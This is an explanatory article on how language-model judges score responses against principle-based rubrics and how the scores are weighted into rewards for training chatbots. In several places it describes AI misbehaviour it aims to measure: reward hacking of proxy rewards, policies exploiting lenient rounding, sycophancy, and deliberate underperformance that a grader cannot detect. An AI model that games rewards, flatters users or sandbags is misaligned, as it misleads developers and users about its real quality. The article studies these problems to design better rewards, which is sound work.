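# Learned judges that combine principle-based critiques into reward scores

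## What these judges do and the ideas they rest on

A company that builds a chatbot starts with a language model trained to continue text, then trains it further to give useful and safe replies. Much of this further training uses rewards. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the response receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. For arithmetic or code, a program can often set the reward by checking the answer. No program can check whether a reply about medicines is clear or warns of the right danger, so developers use another language model, the judge, which papers also call a grader, a verifier or a generative reward model. The developers write principles, which are general statements of what good responses do, such as "be honest about uncertainty". The judge uses these principles to assess a response,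 writes a critique explaining its reasons, and returns scores. A rule then combines the scores into one reward.

Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. The developers have turned their principles into a rubric, a list of criteria each specific enough for a judge to mark 1 or 0. This rubric has four criteria: the response is accurate, gives the main warning, is clear, and is brief. Response A correctly explains, in six rambling paragraphs, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of some tablets. It scores 1, 1, 0, 0. Response B gives the same warning in two clear sentences but wrongly adds that taking the ibuprofen with food removes the risk. It scores 0, 1, 1, 1. With equal weights, A earns 0.50 and B earns 0.75, so B wins despite its false medical claim, even though the judge marked all four criteria correctly.

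### From preferences to a reward

A reward model is any model that assigns a response the score used in training. Most reward models have learned from preference data: pairs or rankings of responses to the same prompt, with labels from people or models for which is better. A label records only which response won, so training needs an assumption that links wins to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, traces to the modelling of matches among many players. Each response has a hidden strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

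P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training recipe, which follows from the formula. The builder adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, runs both responses through the model, and minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Builders usually make only one pass over the data, because more passes cause overfitting.

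Only differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 7 is meaningless without another score to compare it with. The formula also gives a way to check a rubric. If the two ibuprofen responses had Bradley–Terry scores of 0.50 and 0.75, people would choose A about 44% of the time. If they actually choose A 90% of the time, A should lead by about 2.2, and the weighting has to change.

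### Training against the reward

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy itself does not change. Sun argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and that Bradley–Terry is therefore one option among several. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n, since any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order selects the same response.

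Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. One widely used method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses (64 in the original experiments). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

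Training makes each word of a response more likely if the response has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Because GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, it doesn't need a separate model to predict rewards, as the earlier method, PPO, did. GRPO also penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen reference copy of itself. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

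With only A and B in the group, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so A gets −1 and B gets +1. The update pushes the policy toward the false claim about food. It would be just as large if B had led by only 0.01, because the size of the lead cancels out in a group of two. In larger groups the spacing between scores also affects the update, so correct ranking alone is not quite enough for GRPO. If every response in the group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

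### Why the reward is only a proxy

Training raises a proxy reward, which is an estimate of the quality developers want, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows how noisy those comparisons can be. Of 300,000 labels drawn at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% contradicted the true ordering. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without the intended improvement in quality. Aouad and colleagues define a related term, over-optimisation, more narrowly, requiring true quality to fall while the proxy rises.

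To measure how a proxy's score diverges from the true reward, experimenters need a true reward they can observe, so they let a large reward model stand in for the human. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established this set-up. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the stand-in's score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, while the proxy's score kept rising. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and much smaller proxies, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The largest true gain that best-of-n could reach grew with the square root of log M. By that formula alone, this 500-fold increase in M multiplies the gain by about 1.4.

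The exact shape is less certain than the slowness, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The experiments used no human labels and trained no policy; they only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written. Still, the results make it unlikely that a builder can escape the problem by collecting more labels. The limit on how far the policy may move has to depend on how much the proxy has learned.

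### Where the principles came in

Another drawback of preference labels is that nobody can read through a hundred thousand of them and work out what the policy is learning to do. Two projects in 2022 responded by writing down the aims of training.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 short rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Human raters took one rule at a time, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it did. A rule model trained on these records estimated the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule, and a separate model learned which responses people preferred. The training reward was the sum of the preference score and the unweighted mean of the rule scores, after both were put on a common scale, plus small programmed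 rewards for valid and concise replies. Raters who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used a language model instead of human labelers to judge harm. The model received two responses and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and chose the better response by that principle. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained one ordinary preference model on them all. Drawing principles at random seemed to make the preference model more robust. But that model combines the principles into a single score, which can't be broken down to show how a response did on any one of them.

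Sparrow scored each rule separately but relied on people to label violations, while Constitutional AI needed less human labeling but merged the scores. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) combines the two approaches. A model grades yes/no statements, and each score gets a fitted linear weight.

Constitutional AI also used written critiques, in a stage before the comparisons. The model criticised its own response under a principle and then rewrote it. The critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but the rewritten responses were generally less harmful, so a better response was not evidence that the critique behind it was sound. In large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

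### Numbers, critiques and comparisons

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by what they output. Scalar models output only a number, semi-scalar models output a critique and a number, and generative models output only text, from which a program extracts a score, by default a whole number from 1 to 10. The difference matters most when a builder runs the model more than once. A scalar model returns the same number for the same response every time, but a model that writes critiques can produce a different one on each run, and the builder can pool the results. A person can also read the critique to learn why a response lost a mark for accuracy, if the critique actually determined the score.

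It is less clear whether writing a critique first improves the verdict. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert still places generative judges behind ordinary reward models on tests of reward models. But when Liu and colleagues built both kinds from the same base model, the generative kind scored slightly higher overall.

Reasoning before judging can also make the scores less fine-grained. Bai and colleagues noticed that when a model reasons before choosing between two options, its probabilities for them tend to land near 0 and 1. They clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60% and got better behaviour. *RRC* (2026) describes the same problem in a judge that reasons about a single response before scoring it. Its verdicts were nearly certain and barely separated responses of similar quality. This hurts GRPO, which learns from score differences within a group.

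Judges also differ in how many responses they evaluate at a time. A pointwise judge scores a single response, while a pairwise judge compares two and picks the better one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise scoring when each candidate needs its own score, and pairwise judging when relative quality matters more. Comparing two responses seems easier than scoring one. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), whose benchmark spans several media, generative judges were significantly more accurate with pairs than with single responses.

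*RewardAnything* (2025) points out that computation grows linearly with the number of responses for pointwise scoring and with its square for pairwise scoring. A group of 64 responses takes 64 pointwise judgments, or 2,016 comparisons if every pair is compared once. Pairwise verdicts can also flip when the two responses swap places. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which studies image generation, found this most in smaller models and warns that such flips would give the policy contradictory rewards.

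Its compromise is to train the judge on pairs of responses but reward the policy with scores for single responses. *IRPM* (2026) takes a similar approach with judges that write critiques. The judge sees one response at a time and produces several critiques and scores for the preferred response and several for the rejected one. It is then rewarded based on how the scores compare across the two groups.

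### Aggregators and meta-judges

Papers use similar words for three jobs that a builder needs to keep apart.

An aggregator combines scores on several criteria into one. It takes the four scores for response B and returns 0.75. It receives only the scores, not the critique behind them.

A meta-judge evaluates critiques. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, define it by its inputs, which are the prompt, the responses, and a judge's evaluation of them. A builder can use a meta-judge after the judge has finished training, without changing the judge. Suppose the builder samples the judge eight times on response B, and the judge catches the false claim about food in five critiques and misses it in three. The meta-judge rates all eight, and the builder discards the low-rated ones and uses the scores in the rest to decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues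 select critiques this way, using what they call a meta RM.

Builders can also use a meta-judge during the judge's training, where it affects what the judge learns. Suppose a critique correctly marks B as inaccurate but gives the false reason that ibuprofen is an antibiotic. A training reward based only on marks would reinforce both the mark and the reason. If a meta-judge supplies part of the reward, the builder can withhold credit for the bad reason. Some papers call a model in this role a meta-verifier, and the builder may not need it once the judge is trained.

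Confusing these jobs leads to the wrong fix. In the ibuprofen example, every mark is already correct and the fault lies in the equal weights, so a meta-judge cannot help. If the judge had missed the false claim, changing the weights would not have helped. Silva and colleagues are cautious about using models to check other models, because the models share similar biases and a meta-judge therefore mostly checks whether a judgment is consistent with itself rather than whether it is true.

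### The order of the work

A builder starts with principles and turns them into criteria that a judge can score. The builder can then fit weights for those scores to preference data, and decide whether to use a weighted sum or a different rule, such as one where a false medical claim fails a response whatever its other scores. Next, the builder trains the judge, perhaps adding votes over repeated critiques and a meta-judge that rewards sound reasons, and tests it before using it to train the policy. Testing has to continue during policy training, because the policy's responses keep changing and the earlier tests covered only the old ones. The builder therefore keeps some stronger judges out of training as reference judges, and watches for the point at which the training judge's scores keep rising but the reference judges' scores do not.

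## Turning principles into criteria and scoring responses on them

AI companies usually set out their principles in long prose documents. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and removed much of its detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). As such a document becomes more general, whoever writes the criteria has to make more of the decisions.

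Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored items. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the text into sections and assigned each to a sub-agent, a separate run of the model. The sub-agents identified specific behaviours that the constitution encourages or discourages and wrote an item for each. Every item contains a quotation from the constitution, a definition of the behaviour, a scale with a description of each level, and notes for the grader.

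One item scores, from 0 to 2, how a model responds to clever arguments for crossing a line that Claude must never cross. A model that holds firm scores 0, even if it admits it can't answer the argument. It scores 1 if it wavers, for example by suggesting an exception "just this once", and 2 if it crosses the line or comes close. A conversation with no such argument also scores 0.

### Four requirements

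Gaebler and colleagues wanted the rubric to have coverage, coherence, monotonicity and judgeability. Coverage means that the rubric includes a broad range of behaviours, well beyond those the builder plans to adjust. For instance, they scored accuracy and clarity alongside political advocacy, because changing the weight on one behaviour might otherwise shift others that no item measures.

A coherent item measures only one behaviour. An early item measured political balance, but it could not distinguish a response that argued both sides well from one that argued neither. Two items replaced it, one measuring how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and the other how fully it develops right-leaning arguments.

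Monotonicity means that a higher score always indicates more of the same behaviour. If a single scale ran from too harsh to too soft, the best feedback would be in the middle, and no positive or negative weight could give it the highest reward. The rubric therefore has separate items for excessive harshness and excessive softness.

An item is judgeable if a grader can score it consistently from the information available, including when the behaviour never comes up. A factual answer, for example, shouldn't lose marks for lacking critical feedback when the user didn't need any. Gaebler and colleagues left out deliberate underperformance because a grader can't detect it from a single response without knowing what the model can do.

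### One principle worked through

For the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, a first attempt at turning the principle "be honest about uncertainty" into a criterion might be "The response admits what is uncertain and is firm about what is established."

- C: "A few days of ibuprofen won't affect your blood pressure."
- D: "Ibuprofen could perhaps affect blood pressure in some people, but it's hard to say."
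- E: "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. How much a few days' use matters varies from person to person."

C is overconfident, and D hedges about an established effect. A yes/no judge gives both a 0, although their faults are opposite, and gives E a 1. If a GRPO group contains only answers like C and D, the policy learns nothing from this criterion. A builder who finds that the policy hedges too much also can't raise the penalty for hedging without raising the penalty for overconfidence.

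Splitting the criterion gives two items, each with its own guidance:

| | Overstated certainty | Needless hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Claims stated more firmly than the evidence allows | Doubt attached to points that the evidence settles |
| 0 | None, or no claim needs qualifying | None, or the question has no settled points |
| 1 | A minor claim is too firm | A settled point has a needless qualifier but is still clear |
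| 2 | A claim the user might act on is too firm | The user can't tell what is settled |
| Notes | Score plainly false claims under accuracy, not here | Advice to ask a doctor is not hedging in itself |

C now scores 2 and 0, D scores 0 and 2, and E scores 0 on both. Higher numbers are worse, so both items need negative weights. The note about false claims prevents double counting, so response B, which wrongly said that food removes the risk, loses marks only for accuracy. The remaining weakness is that the judge has to know the evidence on ibuprofen. For a small judge, the builder should attach a short reference note to the prompt.

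### Revising the items

Gaebler and colleagues tested the wording of their items by having a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, score the same responses repeatedly on each one. If the scores changed from run to run, the item was probably unclear. Consistent scores can still be wrong, so separate editor agents also read a sample of the responses before rewriting definitions, levels and notes. They then checked each rewrite on new responses. Its scores had to be consistent, and the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses had to keep the same sign, since a reversal would suggest that the item now measured something else. The responses came from the helpfulness part of a public preference dataset, so this test probably did little to improve items about rare dangers.

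The researchers used only 89 of the 329 items in their experiments and fitted the reward weights on those. They kept an item if its scores varied enough in at least one of four test settings, or if they planned to adjust its weight. The threshold was an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is that of a yes/no mark that comes out "yes" 10% of the time. This saves a lot of grading, but it can also remove an item about a catastrophic behaviour because none of the test prompts involved it. A builder who moves to new kinds of prompts has to select the items again.

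### Behaviour that a single response cannot show

The first version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as praise. But a good poem deserves praise, and training against praise could make a model grudging without making its judgment more independent. Discrimination raises the same problem. A low rating for a female job candidate may be fair, so the test is whether an otherwise identical man would have received the same rating.

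Gaebler and colleagues therefore score these behaviours by comparison. Suppose a user writes "I really like this poem" and the model rates it 4 out of 5. The grader removes the user's opinion from the conversation, leaves the poem unchanged, and gets a fresh response from the same model. If the fresh rating is 3, the original rating was shifted toward what the user wanted to hear. The grader records the direction of the shift and its size, from 0 (no meaningful shift) to 4 (almost nothing in common), ignoring differences in tone and length. A shift toward the user's wishes counts as sycophancy, and a shift away counts under a separate item, "performative independence", so the policy can't avoid the penalty by contradicting everyone. For discrimination, the grader removes names, pronouns and other identity markers that are irrelevant to the task, and records only the size of the change.

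The method requires an extra rewrite and an extra response for each score, and only three of the 89 items use it. It is also noisy, because a model may rate the same poem 3 one time and 4 the next. The grader has instructions not to guess whether a difference is random, on the theory that random differences average out over many comparisons. They do in an evaluation of the whole model, but in a reward for a single response the noise remains unless the builder runs several comparisons.

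### Fixed rubrics, prompt-specific rubrics and recovered criteria

A fixed rubric like this one applies the same items to every prompt. People can review it once, and the builder can estimate each item's weight from preference data because the item recurs across many prompts. But most items are irrelevant to most prompts, and none can specify the particular facts a good answer needs.

A rubric written for one prompt can include specific requirements, such as a warning that ibuprofen may weaken some blood pressure tablets. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, wrote such rubrics for questions about images. Several strong models proposed criteria, and a further step merged them. Where an answer had a definite value, such as a time on a clock, a model only extracted the value from the response, and a program compared it with the correct one.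 They withheld the correct value from the extracting model, which might have copied it. They also withheld the image from all judges, which might have solved the problem themselves and credited an answer that the response never gave. Across 15 benchmarks, policies trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than policies rewarded for verifiable answers alone, although the system also changed how scores were combined. Prompt-specific rubrics are hard to oversee because nobody can read tens of thousands of them. There is also no data from which to fit the weight of a criterion that occurs only once. Some judges write their own principles as they score.

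Builders can also work backwards from preference data. Auto-Rubric, the method of Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, starts with a language model that reads a pair of responses and writes criteria to explain why one won. The model then judges the pair by those criteria and revises them, up to ten times, if it picks the loser. To remove repetition, an algorithm represents the meaning of each criterion as a vector and keeps adding whichever criterion most increases

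C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n)),

where the columns of E are the vectors, n is the number of criteria and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The quantity grows as the criteria cover more distinct meanings. With vectors of length 1, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, and adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. After 70 preference pairs, new criteria had stopped adding anything, and the method sorted the roughly 60 that remained under five headings.

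With this rubric, an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy at picking the better response on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model trained on 26 million pairs from the same base model scored 78.2%. But a related reward model with a different base scored 86.5%, so 70 pairs don't replace large-scale training. The rubric's headings are also broad. "Factual Accuracy & Context Consistency" combines two requirements, which may be fine for a judge that picks a winner but not for one that must give separate scores.

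In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) write a new rubric for each pair of responses. A large model analyses the two responses separately, quoting evidence for each strength and fault, and then turns the differences into a few criteria. A filter discards any rubric that leads a judge to pick the wrong winner. They used 3,000 examples to train a smaller model to write such rubrics. In one case, a user wanted an executive summary and one response broke off mid-sentence. A judge without a rubric preferred that response because it was longer and more detailed. The generated rubric required a complete summary, and with it the judge chose correctly.

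Contrasting the two responses seems to improve the rubrics. Averaged over three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.4% with no rubric, 79.0% with rubrics that a model wrote in one step, and 85.8% with the contrastive ones. However, the rubric writer sees both responses first. This works for choosing between two responses, but a GRPO group of 64 needs one set of criteria for all of them. The filter also checks only which response wins overall, so a bad criterion can survive if the other criteria outweigh it.

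These approaches work well together. A fixed rubric can contain the principles whose weights the builder wants to control, and prompt-specific criteria can supply the facts. Recovered criteria are probably most useful for finding gaps in the principles, because they reproduce the labelers' preferences, including any preference for flattery.

### Yes or no, a grade, or a probability

The simplest score is 1 for yes and 0 for no, but a yes can count against the response. The rubrics in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include undesirable properties with negative weights, so a 1 on those lowers the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) instead words each pitfall as something to avoid, so a 1 is always good. Either convention works, but a builder who mixes them up will reward responses for having the fault.

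Yes/no marks force the judge to round half-met criteria up or down, and policies can exploit the rounding up. Grades avoid this by allowing partial credit. Yu and colleagues allow 0, 0.5 or 1, and many scales have more levels. With more levels, though, the judge needs more information about how people use them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three inexpensive language models the text of each criterion but no worked examples. On yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies, the judges matched human labels 70% to 80% of the time. On essays by language learners, they gave the exact human grade only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time. On another set, all three did worse than a rule that ignored the responses and always predicted the same grades.

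The judges gave lower grades than people did on six of the seven graded datasets, possibly because of rating conventions they had not been given. Scoring every response too low by the same amount would do little harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes the offset, but ranking responses in the wrong order would do harm. Worked examples are an obvious remedy, and Gaebler and colleagues supplied them for 86 of their 89 items.

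A judge can also return a probability. It reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, and instead of letting it write a verdict, the builder looks up the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The log-odds are

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No),

and sigmoid(Δ) turns them into a score between 0 and 1. If "Yes" has probability 0.60 and "No" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, then Δ is 1.39 and the score is 0.80. Two responses that would both get a plain "yes" can now score 0.95 and 0.65, which gives GRPO a difference to learn from. But 0.65 may mean that the response half meets the criterion or that the judge isn't sure, and the number alone doesn't distinguish the two.

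*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared written verdicts and log-odds with a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations. It measured agreement with GPT-4o's labels on science questions, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 0.44 with written verdicts, 0.45 with log-odds and 0.84 with the probe. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored 0.61, 0.76 and 0.86, respectively. Log-odds helped the larger judge, but the smaller judge's activations held information about the criterion that was missing from both its written verdicts and its log-odds.

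As a GRPO reward, the small probe also trained a better policy than the 8-billion-parameter judge with written verdicts (0.643 against 0.594 on the final rubric score), and the judge took 10.7 times as long to score responses. The 8-billion-parameter probe trained the worst policy, at 0.506, even though it was the most accurate on fixed responses. Its scores bunched near the extremes, which may have left too little difference between scores within each group. A probe also writes no critique to explain its scores.

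### One criterion at a time or all together

A judge that reads the whole rubric at once may let its impression of one quality affect its scores for the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite evidence of related effects in language models. Judging each item separately guards against this and leaves room for that item's own notes and worked examples, but it takes more requests. Gaebler and colleagues graded one item at a time and needed about 2.35 million grades for just one of their three models.

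Yu and colleagues get every score for a response in a single output. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts up to four criteria in each request. Rao and Callison-Burch had their language-model judges assess the criteria both together and separately and reached the same broad conclusions, which suggests that joint judging is often acceptable. They also tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer, cover all the criteria in one request and write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

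Judging fewer criteria also reduces computation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) selects the criteria expected to be most informative about the quality of the current responses. Judging only half the criteria produced a policy whose average score was within 0.1 points of that of a policy trained with ordinary GRPO on the full rubric. For a rubric with many overlapping items, this may be better than putting all the criteria in one request, because the judge can still consider each remaining criterion separately.

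## Fitting weights that turn criterion scores into one reward

Once a judge has scored every criterion, the simplest aggregator multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where s₁ to sₖ are the scores and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. A builder could set the weights by hand, but it is hard to say whether accuracy matters three times or five times as much as brevity. Saying which of two responses is better is usually easier, and the builder can work back from many such choices to the weights. To do this, the builder uses R as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that A wins with probability sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)), and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

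In the ibuprofen example, response A is accurate but rambling, and scores 1, 1, 0, 0 for accuracy, the main warning, clarity and brevity. Response B makes a false claim about food and scores 0, 1, 1, 1, so it won when the weights were equal. Suppose the fitted weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The rewards are then 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B, so the formula predicts that people choose A with probability sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

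The fitting algorithm reaches such weights in small steps. Equal weights of 0.25 give A a probability of 0.44. If a rater chooses A, that prediction was too low by 0.56. Each weight then changes by this error, times the difference between A's and B's scores on its criterion, times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the accuracy weight rises from 0.25 to 0.306, and the clarity and brevity weights fall to 0.194. The warning weight stays at 0.25 because both responses gave the warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed scores, this is standard logistic regression, which can run on a laptop.

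### What the comparisons can determine

Comparisons between A and B determine only the accuracy weight minus the clarity and brevity weights. If 82% of people choose A, any weights that make this difference 1.5 fit equally well, including 1.5 for accuracy and 0 for the other two. Other pairs are needed to estimate each weight separately. If every response in the data gives the main warning, the warning weight could be anything. A builder should therefore collect pairs that differ on each criterion, and distrust the weight of any criterion that hardly varies.

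Criteria that almost always vary together cause a similar problem. If the clear responses in the data are always the brief ones, the comparisons determine the sum of the clarity and brevity weights but not how to divide it between them. A clarity weight of 3 and a brevity weight of −2 would then predict the choices as well as 0.5 for each, but they would reward a policy for making clear responses longer. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large weights. It also keeps the accuracy weight from growing without limit when the accurate response wins every comparison.

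Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged and raises the predicted probability for A from 0.82 to 0.95. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the overall scale of the weights cancels out. The scale does matter if the builder adds the weighted sum to another reward.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the method for language models in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. A language model scored each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and they added length as a fourteenth. They standardized the features to mean 0 and variance 1, then fitted a weight for each by regularized logistic regression. To test consistency, they fitted the weights separately on two halves of the data and compared how the two versions scored responses. Agreement between the versions was stable from about 500 comparisons onward,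 while ordinary preference models agreed poorly, especially with little data.

They also used each kind of model to select the best of 16 responses, and had Claude 2 compare the selected response with a random one from the same 16. On general assistant prompts, Claude 2 preferred the selected response 74% of the time with the fitted weights and 59% with an ordinary preference model built from the same language model. On Stack Exchange questions the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the error. The weights are easy to misread without knowing which way each scale runs. In one version, for example, the largest positive weight belonged to a feature called "fail-to-consider-context".

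Standardizing matters because judges use scales differently. If one judge's scores all lie between 8 and 9 and another's range from 2 to 9, a plain mean mostly reflects the second judge. *EvoLM* (2026) compared ways of combining rewards from five small judges and attributed the poor results of score averaging to calibration differences that destroyed the rank order. The policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3%, while those trained with combinations scored 66.2% to 67.7%.

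### Rule Based Rewards

The Rule Based Rewards method, which Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, used a sum with fitted weights to train refusals. The researchers already had a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which included unsafe requests. They wanted to add a correction to make the language model refuse the right requests in the right way. A policy document stated which of three responses each type of request should get: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people at risk of self-harm, or compliance.

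They broke these requirements into yes/no propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the language is judgmental. A grader model read the prompt, the response and one proposition, and the researchers used its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as a numerical feature. To tune the grader's instructions, they labelled 518 responses by hand. On those responses, the grader's mean accuracy rose with model size, from 44% for the smallest model (below the 50% expected from random guessing) to 68%, 75% and 94% for the largest.

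The researchers also used the propositions to define five broader classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To get the probability of a class, they multiplied the probabilities of its propositions and normalized across classes, so a low probability for any one proposition lowers the class's product. For instance, if a refusal contains an apology with probability 0.90, declines clearly with probability 0.95 and is free of judgmental language with probability 0.90, the product for "ideal" is 0.77. Propositions and classes together had 18 to 23 weights, depending on which response the request called for.

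The comparisons needed no human raters. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses with specified traits. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. Filters checked that each response had the intended traits. The written rules then determined the ranking.

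The total reward is the helpfulness score plus the weighted sum of the features:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is the i-th feature. The fitting loss is not Bradley–Terry but a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which one response ranks above the other:

loss = max(0, 1 − (R_total(better) − R_total(worse))).

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. A Bradley–Terry loss would keep rewarding a wider lead, but here rules determine the rankings, so there is no human disagreement to model as a probability. The loss includes the helpfulness score, so the weights are only as large as they need to be to correct it. If the helpfulness model gives a perfect refusal 0.2 and bomb-making instructions 1.0, the weighted features have to favour the refusal by 1.8 for it to lead by 1.

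Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers measured how often a worse response outscored the ideal one on held-out prompts. Anyone building a similar reward can run the same test, which takes very little compute compared with a training run.

They then trained three large policies and had members of the team, who didn't know which model wrote which response, check the results:

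| Training reward | Free of disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The rules scored 97.1 and human feedback 91.7, because the rules caused far fewer needless refusals, not because they prevented more harm. The helpfulness-only policy also scored higher than human feedback, which shows how much F1 depends on weighting the two kinds of error equally. A builder who cares much more about preventing disallowed content might choose the policy trained on human data.

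The first version of the human data had too few examples of raters marking down refusals of safe requests, and the resulting policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers fixed the data before making the comparison above. With a rule-based reward, they could have fixed such a problem by editing a proposition and refitting the weights.

They also tried weights set by hand, from 1 for "ideal" to −1 for "disallowed", which generally produced more needless refusals than the fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by 10 made the policy about as safe as the one trained on human data, with many fewer refusals of safe requests. The overall size of the weights determines how far safety can override helpfulness.

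### Ten judges and simulated raters

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more flexible function of judges' scores would predict ratings better than a simple mean. Ten judges, each with its own rubric, scored 2,000 responses for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and creativity. The target ratings came from a language model that played one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive, chosen at random for each response. The researchers fitted the functions on 80% of the responses and tested them on the rest.

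One aggregator was a small neural network. Another was a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve:

R = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₀(s₁₀).

Conciseness, for instance, could raise the rating up to a point and make no difference after that. A person can still plot each curve and read it. The results are in R², the share of the variation in ratings that an aggregator predicts:

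| Aggregator | R² |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled by linear regression | 0.544 |
| Plain mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | 0.353 |

The paper reports an improvement of about 15% over the plain mean, but more than half of it, 0.046 out of 0.080, comes from rescaling the mean. Rescaling multiplies the mean by a positive constant and adds another constant, which cannot change a ranking. Best-of-n would select the same response, and GRPO would compute the same advantages. The improvement relevant to training is therefore at most the remaining 0.034, and even that is uncertain because Sprejer and colleagues reported no measure of ranking. The table also has no ordinary weighted sum of the ten scores, so it is unclear how much of the 0.034 requires curves and how much would come from unequal weights alone.

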